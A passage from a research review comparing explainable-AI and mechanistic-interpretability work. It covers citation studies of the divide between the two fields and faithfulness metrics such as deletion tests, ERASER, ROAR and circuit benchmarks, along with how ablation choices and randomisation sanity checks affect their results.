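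This gap has since narrowed. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list causal abstraction twice among their eleven milestones in MI. In August 2025, Goodfire and Anthropic invited academic and industry researchers to a meeting on the next five years of interpretability. Potts (2025) drafted a discussion paper for it, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*.

Saphra and Wiegreffe are otherwise critical of the newcomers, but acknowledge that they brought energy and resources to the study of language models. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) counted 90 papers in the interpretability track of two leading language conferences, ACL and EMNLP, in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that had existed since 2020. But MI researchers published mainly on blogs and forums until mid-2023, so they can't have written most of these papers. They may have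 contributed more through jobs, grants and publicity, though it is unclear how much of that benefited researchers working on feature attribution.

### XAI's distance from the centre of AI

The most ambitious sociological study of XAI comes from CNIL, the French data protection authority. *The field of explainable AI* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2024) described a collection of more than 12,000 papers, which had grown to over 16,000 by the time of their fuller account in 2025.

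Berkouk and colleagues report that only 10 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI appear in their collection, and only one co-wrote any of the 100 most-cited XAI publications. They also found that nearly 60% of the 100 most-cited XAI authors had published nothing on deep learning before they took up XAI. Many came from other parts of computer science or from fields that apply AI, such as medicine, which produces more XAI papers than any discipline except computer science.

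Berkouk and colleagues conclude that XAI is a "frontier space" between AI developers and the outside world. Regulators, users and the public demand explanations, and XAI researchers respond with new methods. Berkouk and colleagues hypothesize that this absorbs criticism and shields the people who build the models, though they say the hypothesis needs confirmation and stress that XAI researchers do not intend this effect. They think it would explain why the field keeps producing methods without agreeing on how to judge them. As a symptom, they note that literature reviews make up at least five times as large a share of publications in XAI as in comparable areas of computer science, and that these reviews classify the methods in competing ways.

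The figures show that XAI is somewhat separate from the development of AI models, but they are weaker evidence for the shield. Berkouk and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 most-cited AI authors publish in other specialised areas, so 10 may not be unusually low for XAI. The methods could also vary simply because doctors, loan applicants and engineers need different explanations.

Their account never mentions MI, which developed inside companies that build models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Casper accused the MI community of neglecting work on entanglement by Bengio, who is one of the most-cited researchers in AI and served as a senior adviser on the survey by Barez and colleagues. XAI and MI therefore seem to have recruited from different groups, which makes mutual ignorance likely but doesn't show how extensive it is. The shield hypothesis, if correct, might also apply to MI,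 because a company can use research on the inside of its own models to reassure the public.

### What the citation studies measured

In *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, Alon Jacovi (2023) assembled XAI-Scholar, a collection of 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022. He searched titles and abstracts for twenty keywords, including "explainability", "interpretability", "saliency" and "feature attribution", and kept the papers that matched at least two. He then added papers from existing reading lists and from the citations of those he had already collected.

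None of Jacovi's keywords includes "mechanistic" or "circuit". The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" matches only one keyword, and a paper needs two to pass the keyword test. The survey by Barez and colleagues would fail because its title and abstract contain only "interpretability". The review by Sawant and Krejčí would pass because its abstract also criticises "explainable AI". Jacovi's other steps could still have brought in some MI papers, but he acknowledges that he probably missed work that uses different terminology.

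Jacovi also ranked the computer science papers that XAI researchers in that field cite most. LIME came first, with 1.4% of these citations, followed by SHAP with 1.0%. The 2013 paper on saliency maps and the paper on integrated gradients each received 0.6%. Nothing from the Circuits thread was in the top ten, but this is weak evidence of neglect, because very little MI research had reached academic conferences by 2022. The list does include Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 study of image networks, with 0.5%, and Barez and colleagues count that study as part of the history of MI.

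Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, expanded Jacovi's collection to 20,604 papers connected by 306,668 citations. An algorithm grouped papers that cite one another heavily into research areas. To measure contact between two areas, they divided the number of citations between them by the number that could exist:

contact = citations between A and B / (papers in A × papers in B)

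If one area has 100 papers and the other has 50, there are 5,000 possible citations between them. If 25 of these exist, the contact is 0.5%.

The areas with the least contact, which Cunningham and Greene call knowledge silos, included the diagnosis of COVID-19 from chest images and the study of greenhouse gas emissions from soil. They suggest that isolation does practical harm, citing a review that found methodological flaws had left all the COVID-19 detection systems it covered unfit for clinical use. The review does not show that isolation caused those flaws.

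Cunningham and Greene also looked for pairs of areas that cited each other far less than expected. They predicted how often two areas would cite each other from the similarity of their texts and citation habits, then compared this with the actual rate. For example, research on counterfactual explanations and several areas of computer vision cited each other less than predicted, as did research on contrastive explanations and work on conversational language systems. Cunningham and Greene do not identify MI as an area, but their results show that XAI researchers often neglect other XAI research. A low citation rate between XAI and MI would therefore not by itself show an unusual divide.

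Interpretability looks much better connected to the rest of the field in language research. Mosbach and colleagues built a network of 185,384 papers, consisting of papers from the ACL and EMNLP conferences of 2018 to 2023 and the papers that cite them or that they cite. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. A randomly chosen 2023 interpretability paper had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen 2023 machine translation paper. Interpretability was also the second most central track, after large language models, measured by how often a paper lies on the shortest path between two others in the network.

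Mosbach and colleagues used a classifier to assign most papers to a track, and it identified interpretability papers with 78.1% accuracy on one test and 87.8% on another. They therefore also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of that group, 60% said interpretability research gave them ideas for their own work. Only nine of the 138 said it had no effect on their work, though people who value the subject may have been more likely to respond.

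Interpretability is therefore not marginal within language research, even if XAI is marginal within AI as a whole. But Mosbach and colleagues put research on explaining predictions and research on internal computations in one category, so their results can't show whether researchers in the two areas read each other's work. They also found that the most influential papers outside interpretability often cite its findings without building on them, so even frequent citation between XAI and MI would not prove that researchers in either tradition were using the other's ideas.

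### How few papers use the name

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for the names of both traditions.

| Search phrase | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 |
| "Mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 |

The figures for MI are rough. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka elsewhere give a total of 24 papers for the same phrase, which is less than the sum of the figures for the three years. They also note that such searches miss blog and forum posts, as well as research on circuits or probes that does not use the phrase.

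They preferred the Scopus database, where their search also covered preprints, and found rapid growth in MI there since 2020. But the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" also returned papers from other sciences, where a "mechanistic" model is based on physical or biological causes. Adding "machine learning" to the search reduced the number of results. The problem of unrelated papers was worst in PubMed, a medical database, where one result combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of brain tumours.

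An XAI paper may cite no MI work because the MI field is small, rather than out of neglect. By a rough count, the database contained 85 XAI papers for every MI paper in 2024. If an XAI researcher chose 50 references at random from that year's papers in the table, fewer than one on average would be about MI. Size cannot explain why an MI paper would cite no XAI work, because MI researchers have a very large XAI literature to cite.

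### What surveys leave out

Sawant and Krejčí explicitly include papers on circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and methods for steering a model through its activations, and exclude "purely surface-level explanations" and "black-box perturbations". They know the excluded work, since they describe LIME, SHAP and several kinds of saliency map in their introduction. They present these methods as an earlier stage that mechanistic interpretability has moved beyond.

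Taken literally, these rules exclude occlusion but include activation patching, although the two use the same calculation. The rules make sense for a review of networks' internals, but they keep its readers from seeing this.

Barez and colleagues draw a less rigid boundary. They give input attribution little space, but they connect current MI to earlier research on saliency maps and feature attribution, and they discuss what doubts about the faithfulness of attributions imply for probing. Barez's co-authors include Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the history of the divide, and Mor Geva, who worked on the study by Mosbach and colleagues. Barez and colleagues report that formerly scattered research communities have increasingly come together under the name MI, but their examples are researchers who studied the internals of language and vision models, not those who test explanations on users.

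XAI surveys differ in how they treat MI. Sarpong and Commey leave it out. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka include it but contrast its organised study of AI systems with the "divide-and-conquer methods" of the rest of the field, and none of the eleven MI milestones they list is a feature attribution method.

These boundaries are only weak evidence of neglect. Every survey has to limit its scope, and someone who leaves a subject out may know it well. The missing citations in the paper by Kramár and colleagues are stronger evidence, because they concern a problem the paper was meant to solve.

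### The missing count

No published study appears to have counted citations between XAI and MI. The claim that they neglect each other therefore rests on testimony such as Casper's and on indirect measures. The closest count in Saphra and Wiegreffe concerns a different divide. Saphra examined the papers at ICML 2020 and found that over three times as many cited work from CVPR, the main computer vision conference, as cited work from any ACL conference.

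Cunningham and Greene's formula could provide a direct count, but someone would first have to decide which papers belong to each tradition. A keyword search would miss much of MI, as Jacovi's rules show. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead assign a paper to MI if its lead authors entered the field through the MI or AI alignment community. Their method would find more of the relevant work, but it partly assumes the social view it is supposed to test, because people who entered a field together are likely to cite one another. It would also be hard to apply to papers such as the one on RelP, whose team came from both traditions. The count would also have to include blog and forum posts, which academic databases leave out.

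## Whether the two measure faithfulness in the same way

Researchers in both traditions usually test an explanation's faithfulness by removing part of the input or the network and measuring how the output changes, even if they ignore each other's papers. Removal poses the same difficulty in both traditions because a network needs some value in every position, so a researcher who removes a pixel or an attention head has to replace it with something else.

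### Measures for feature attribution

Simonyan and colleagues compared their saliency maps with boxes that people had drawn around objects. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) objected that such comparisons would penalise a faithful map if, say, the network recognised a car by the road under it. They proposed two tests that need no human judgement. The deletion test removes pixels from an image, highest-scored first, and tracks the probability p that the network gives to its original answer. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order. For k from 0 to 1:

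deletion = area under the curve of p(image without the top share k of its pixels)

insertion = area under the curve of p(top share k of the pixels alone)

A good map has a low deletion score, because the probability falls quickly, and a high insertion score.

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, applies the same idea to a selection of words. If m is the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer, x is the text and r is the selection, then:

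comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model is 70% sure that a film review is positive. Its confidence drops to 40% without the selected words and to 65% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.3, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. When a method scores every word, *ERASER* averages each measure over several selections, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, and reports the result for random scores for comparison.

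These measures test the order of the scores but not their size. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) describes some that do test size. One is the correlation between each feature's score and the change in output when only that feature is missing. Another, infidelity, is the error in using the scores to predict how the output changes when several features change at once.

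Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses the worry that a network may fail on an image with missing pixels only because it has never seen one. Researchers remove the pixels an attribution method ranks highest, say the top 30%, from every training and test image. They then train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method's score.

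Researchers can also prove that a method satisfies certain axioms. The completeness axiom requires the scores φ to add up to the change in output between the baseline x′ and the real input x:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Sarpong and Commey value such results because these are theorems about a method and don't depend on a particular dataset. But many different sets of scores have the right total, so satisfying the axiom does not show that any one score is correct.

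### Measures for circuits

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit for the Mary sentence by three criteria. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average amount by which the logit for the right name exceeds the logit for the wrong one. They ran C with all other attention heads ablated.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | \|F(M) − F(C)\| is small |
| Completeness | For every set K of heads in the circuit, \|F(M without K) − F(C without K)\| is small |
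| Minimality | For every head v in the circuit, there is a set K of its other heads such that \|F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)\| is large |

F was 3.56 for the whole model and 0.46 lower for the circuit, which therefore recovered 87% of it. A simpler circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers differed from the model by only 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it was the better explanation. The completeness criterion is meant to catch this kind of error. When Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Movers from the model, F fell by only 5% because the backups took over, but a circuit without backups cannot recover in this way.

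A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The full circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes. They then searched for the sets whose removal would most widen the gap between the circuit and the model, and found some that produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original F. Every head passed the minimality test, although some had an effect of only about 1% of F.

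Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, proposed a benchmark that compares methods for finding circuits rather than single circuits. It defines faithfulness as a ratio:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is again a difference between two logits, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. The score f is 0 for a circuit that recovers nothing and 1 for one that matches the network. Each method supplies circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and the benchmark plots f against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under that curve. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. If f were 1.2 at every size, CPR would be 1.2 and CMD would be 0.2.

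Mueller and colleagues wanted two scores because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two aims: finding the components that help with a task, and reproducing whatever the model does, mistakes included. A higher CPR counts as better even above 1, so CPR is a poor measure of faithfulness in the ordinary sense. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 3.20 for EAP-IG on the two-names task in the model Gemma-2. On average, EAP-IG's circuits favored the right name more than three times as strongly as the model did.

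CMD has critics too. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalizes some methods for scoring components correctly. If a method correctly gives a large negative score to a component that works against the answer, that component enters the circuit early, f drops and CMD gets worse.

### Which measures match

The table pairs measures that address the same question. A dash means that none of the measures above fits.

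| Question | Feature attribution | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Can the selected part produce the output alone? | Sufficiency | Faithfulness |
| Does the output collapse without it? | Comprehensiveness | Knocking out the circuit |
| Does the ranking hold up as the selection grows? | Insertion curve | CPR and CMD |
| Do the scores match the effects of removing single parts? | Correlation with single-feature effects | Correlation with exact patching |
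| Does the explanation survive further damage? | – | Completeness |
| Is every selected part needed? | – | Minimality |
| Do the scores add up to the change in output? | Completeness axiom | – |
| Does the task become harder for a new network? | ROAR | – |

Sufficiency and the faithfulness of the Mary circuit have nearly the same formula. But sufficiency is calculated for one input, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged over many sentences before comparing the circuit with the model. A circuit that is much too strong on half the sentences and much too weak on the rest could still appear faithful, because the errors could cancel out in the average.

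The match is also less exact inside a network than the formulas suggest. For an image, pasting the selected pixels onto a grey canvas gives the same picture as greying out all the others, because no pixel is computed from another. In a network, the corresponding procedures differ, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. If researchers run the model on a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's original activations, those activations can also affect the output through connections outside the circuit. If they run the original prompt and replace everything outside the circuit, the original information can only travel through the circuit.

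Some of the shared vocabulary is misleading, such as "completeness", which has a different meaning in each tradition. Suppose a network contains two identical subnetworks, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is active. Giving A a score of 1 and B a score of 0 satisfies the completeness axiom, since the scores add up to 1. As a circuit, A alone is faithful but not complete, because the network would still work if A were removed. A circuit with both subnetworks is complete in Wang and colleagues' sense. But removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so scores based on removing one subnetwork at a time would both be 0, which violates the axiom.

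"Faithfulness" has several meanings even within XAI. *ERASER* uses it for the general property of reflecting what the model relied on, while Liu and colleagues use it for the correlation with single-feature effects. Papers can also define sufficiency with opposite signs, so a high value is good in one paper and bad in another.

### What goes in place of the missing part

Suppose a network outputs 6, with 2 coming from a circuit and 4 from the rest of the network. The rest contributes 3 on average over many inputs, and −1 on one other input. A researcher tests the circuit by replacing the rest's contribution. The last column applies MIB's formula and assumes the circuit's own contribution falls to 0 when the researcher ablates it.

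| Replacement for the rest | New output | Share of the original output | MIB's f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2/6 = 33% | 2/6 = 33% |
| Its mean, 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5/6 = 83% | 2/3 = 67% |
| −1, from the other input | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1/6 = 17% | 2/7 = 29% |

The same circuit scores anywhere from 17% to 83% across the rows. MIB's formula narrows this range by subtracting the output of the fully ablated network, but the score still depends on what replaces the ablated parts.

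The same arithmetic applies to an image if the highlighted pixels contribute 2 and the others 4. The researcher can replace the other pixels with black, grey, a blur or pixels from another photograph, but none of these is neutral. For example, a black patch changes a picture of a snowfield far more than one of the night sky.

Petsiuk and colleagues' insertion and deletion tests differ in whether pixels are added or removed and also, for sensible reasons, in what replaces the missing pixels. For insertion they began with a heavily blurred image, because they noted that pixels pasted onto a plain canvas can create false evidence. A network may take an oval patch for a balloon, for example. Starting from the blurred image raised the scores of all methods. For deletion they used a plain colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

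*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion, in the paper's experiments, starts from a black image that is far from the real one. The paper also finds that spread-out maps do better on insertion and sharp maps on deletion. RISE, the attribution method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with their tests, does best on insertion. The paper's own method does best on deletion, so the recommendation, though reasonable, also favors that method.

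*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) repeated a deletion test, filling the deleted parts of the image with random noise instead of zeros. It argues that the network's confidence falls both because the image has lost information and because the damaged image looks unlike anything in the training data, so a deletion score doesn't separate the two effects.

### How far the Mary circuit's score can move

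Miller and colleagues showed how much such choices matter for circuits. They listed six: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what to put in their place, at which words to intervene, whether to destroy the original signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

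Miller and colleagues then varied the test of the Mary circuit. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections at particular words but had ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores rose substantially. Replacing activations with values from another prompt (resampling) gave lower scores than replacing them with the mean, and ablating at every word also lowered the scores. Some combinations of these choices put the circuit above 100% and others below 0%. The combination that best fits the original description of the circuit had a median well over 100%, which means the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did.

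Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives lower scores on their data.

Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single sentences. They found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits.

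To see whether the choice of replacement affects more than the score, Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One of these outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling therefore leaves the information intact and excludes the connection from the circuit, while replacing it with zero destroys the information and includes the connection. Earlier researchers had taken the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer but tested search methods that used resampling, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, three different methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

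Choosing a replacement is therefore part of specifying the question. For the Mary sentence, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever decides that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it should include only the choice between names. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about attribution. To explain why a model rejected a loan, they recommend replacing a feature independently of the others, which shows what the model uses. To learn which genes affect the response to a drug, they recommend values that fit the remaining features, although this can give credit to features the model ignores.

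### What MIB found

Mueller and colleagues dealt with the problem by standardising the replacement values. Each prompt in MIB comes with an altered version, and a component outside the circuit takes the value it would have on that version. They tested four language models on the two-names task, arithmetic, questions about the colours of objects and school science questions. The table gives the CMD for the two-names task, and a CMD of 0 is best. EAP and EAP-IG are the gradient-based methods that Hanna and colleagues had compared for scoring connections.

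| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| EAP, mean replacement | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, replacement from the altered prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |

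EAP-IG did best on average across the tasks. Hanna and Belinkov, who helped to invent it, also worked on MIB, but the benchmark applies the same formulas to every method and is open to competing methods. Exact patching was too slow for the larger models and did badly on Qwen-2.5, perhaps because the researchers could run it on only a few examples. It also measures the effect of removing one connection at a time, which may not predict what happens when thousands are removed at once.

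Two of the results partly reflect the rules of the benchmark. Methods that used the altered prompt to find circuits beat those that used the mean, which Mueller and colleagues expected because the test also uses the altered prompt. Methods that select whole components do badly at least partly because MIB counts each component as all of its outgoing connections, so their circuits can never be very small. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which uses MIB to test RelP, points out that the benchmark works with attention heads and MLP layers, which are much coarser than neurons.

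MIB includes one model trained to contain a known circuit, and the methods rank differently on it. MIB scores each method by how well it separates the circuit's connections from the others, with 1 as a perfect score. EAP with mean replacement, which had done poorly on CMD, got 0.78. The main version of EAP-IG got 0.71, and exact patching got 0.28, less than the 0.44 for random scores. This is only one model with one circuit, but it suggests that a good CMD does not guarantee that a method has found the right connections.

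One team in the 2025 MIB competition kept only connections whose scores had the same sign across resampled sets of examples. Its method equalled or beat EAP-IG on the two-names task in all four models, but did worse on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. Arad and colleagues describe all the submissions as comparable to or better than the strongest earlier methods, which overstates this result.

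### What retraining measures

Attribution researchers have tried harder to deal with the strangeness of damaged inputs, and Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed why in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was intact, contained only the selected words or lacked them, and attached it to an ordinary classifier. The combined system kept the classifier's answers to intact texts but switched its answer when the detector found that the selected words were missing.

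On film reviews, Hsia and colleagues raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 by deliberately rigging their system, without changing its predictions or explanations for intact reviews. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved with the original classifier. The result shows that the score can depend entirely on how a model treats texts that no user would give it, though not that ordinary classifiers behave this way.

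ROAR avoids this trick because the new network trains on damaged images. But Song, Cha and Seo (2026) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that discarding information about the original network can improve a method's ROAR score. In their example, an image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the correct label is the value of the first. An attribution method ranks one pixel or the other as more important, depending on the network it is explaining, and ROAR removes the higher-ranked pixel. When that is the second pixel, a new network can still read the label from the first. Now suppose someone alters the scores so that the first pixel always ranks higher. The scores then contain no information about the network, but ROAR always removes the pixel that determines the label, so the new network can only guess and the method gets the best possible result.

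Real images show a similar effect. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. A retrained network was 71% accurate when they removed pixels at random, but only 28% accurate when they removed one random rectangle. Neither choice used any information about the network, so ROAR evidently gives better scores for removing pixels in blocks.

The researchers then smoothed the maps from several attribution methods, which makes the high scores clump together. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another simple filter did so in 74. In ROAD, a revised version of ROAR, the counts were 78 and 76. Some of the differences were small, and the results for one method, Grad-CAM, were inconclusive. Still, a blur cannot add information about the network, so a better ROAR score is not by itself evidence of a more faithful map.

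Song and colleagues presented this work at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability and argued that circuit researchers should care because they rely on attribution. But circuit researchers could hardly adopt ROAR itself, because a retrained network might do the task with different heads, and its performance would then reveal little about the original circuit. Within XAI, Hsia and colleagues likewise object that the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining.

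### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether faithfulness can at least rank two circuits of equal size correctly. It scores each circuit on two measures. F is faithfulness, based on how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the model's. Q is the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model (or, in one task, an acceptable answer). Faithfulness misranks a pair if one circuit has the higher F and the other has the higher Q.

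They ran four discovery methods 30 times each on four tasks in pretrained language models, including the two-names task. Besides EAP and EAP-IG, they used ACDC, which tests connections by patching them in turn, and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep. Each cell gives the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked, then the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit.

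| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9%, 1.8 | 23.1%, 2.6 | 44.1%, 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4%, 1.1 | 46.2%, 1.5 | 37.6%, 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6%, 0.9 | 25.2%, 1.3 | 39.9%, 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2%, 2.0 | 18.8%, 4.3 | 42.9%, 11.8 |

The percentages under resampling seem worse than the losses themselves. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is one prompt, so chance may explain some of the reversals. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, F and Q can also disagree without either being wrong, because a small shift in probabilities can change the top answer while a larger one leaves it unchanged. They measured Q with resampling too, so it doesn't show the circuit at work in the intact model.

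Other results are harder to dismiss. Among circuits made by swapping connections in published ones, 333 of the 2,879 reversals under resampling involved a loss of at least five points of Q. With zero replacement, faithfulness misranked 53.4% of pairs on a task about comparing years, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The test replaces the signals that a circuit's components normally receive from the rest of the network, so a circuit can score higher because it works well with the replacements. To check this, they restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score, and the same set also worked on new prompts. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair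 and sometimes restored most of the connections, so 96 is a generous count. But for 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they had defined was enough.

Context distortion resembles the problem with damaged images, except that an activation from another prompt is a value the network really produces. MI researchers often prefer resampling for that reason. The activation can still be wrong for the prompt under study, just as a patch from one real photograph can look wrong in another. Geng and colleagues tried to repair 50 resampling failures and found 49 repairable.

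### Remedies that one side has and the other lacks

Researchers in both traditions have responded by asking for better reporting. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, and Miller and colleagues ask circuit researchers to describe their ablations precisely. Both also compare results with random scores.

XAI has a more direct way to avoid replacement values that don't fit the remaining features. Liu and colleagues generate artificial data from known probability distributions, so they can calculate exactly how likely each value of a missing feature is, given the others. They can also compare SHAP's approximations with exact Shapley values, although this tests the calculation and not whether the Shapley value is the right explanation. Circuit researchers have no equally exact way to choose an activation that fits the signals they leave in place. The partial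 restoration that Geng and colleagues used comes closest, but they offer it as a diagnosis rather than a new measure.

MI researchers use matched prompts, which differ from the original in a single detail, but a photograph of a dog has no obvious counterpart of that kind. Researchers who explain text classifiers could use matched prompts more easily, but *ERASER* deletes the words instead. Wang and colleagues' search for damaging subsets would also transfer well to text classifiers. Someone who thinks a classifier relied on three words could delete one of them and check whether the other two still account for what the classifier does.

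MI researchers can also build networks whose workings they already know, as in the compiled transformers and MIB's trained circuit. And they can test claims about intermediate steps, which a list of input scores doesn't describe. In one of MIB's tests, the claim is that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. While the model works on 17 + 25, researchers replace the activations thought to represent the carry with those from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If the claim is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues used such tests to compare ways of finding the relevant activations, and found that SAE features did no better than individual neurons.

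Finally, researchers can use an account of a mechanism to predict failures on undamaged inputs, which avoids the replacement problem. Wang and colleagues reasoned that GPT-2 small finds the right name by detecting which name is repeated, so repeating both should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the prompt, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%. They acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

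## Whether the same controls defeat both

Running the explanation method on a network that has learned nothing is a cruder control than removing parts of the input or the network. If the explanation looks as convincing as it did for the trained network, it is not evidence of what the trained network learned. Researchers have tried versions of this control on saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In each case, some of the apparent insight into the network came from the input.

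### Saliency maps of untrained networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They worked mainly at Google Brain, where, Olah recalled, many researchers distrusted saliency maps.

In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised single layers and left the rest intact. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. They argued that if a map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network learned real diagnoses or random ones, it does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

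"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In the first test, which randomized the networks' weights, the maps from plain gradients changed substantially, as they should. So did those from Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image using gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also failed. The maps from these two methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that outlines shapes without a neural network.

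With integrated gradients and gradient × input, a viewer could still make out the bird in a photograph after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar. But when they took plus and minus signs into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. An invented example with three pixels from a handwritten digit shows how both results can occur. Each cell in the last two columns gives the gradient, then the score from gradient × input.

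| Pixel | Brightness | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel of the pen stroke | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.4, −0.4 |
| Second pixel of the pen stroke | 1 | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Black background | 0 | 0.7, 0 | −0.6, 0 |

The scores have opposite signs in the two networks, yet both maps show a pen stroke on a blank background, because each score is a gradient multiplied by the pixel's brightness, which is zero in the background. The image determines the shape, and the network determines only the signs and relative sizes of the scores.

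A network's architecture can also produce convincing shapes. Adebayo and colleagues showed that saliency maps of a single convolutional layer with random weights trace the edges in an image. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes at an edge.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Critics accepted that a good explanation should depend on the network's weights but questioned whether the test measures this. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail the test for reasons other than insensitivity to the weights. For example, it objects to comparing maps without the signs of their scores. Adebayo and colleagues also reported correlations that took signs into account, so the objection applies to only some of their comparisons, but ignoring signs matters a great deal for methods like gradient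 × input. The 2022 paper also criticises randomising the output layers first. The early layers then still detect what they learned to detect, so a method that uses their activations can legitimately return a similar map.

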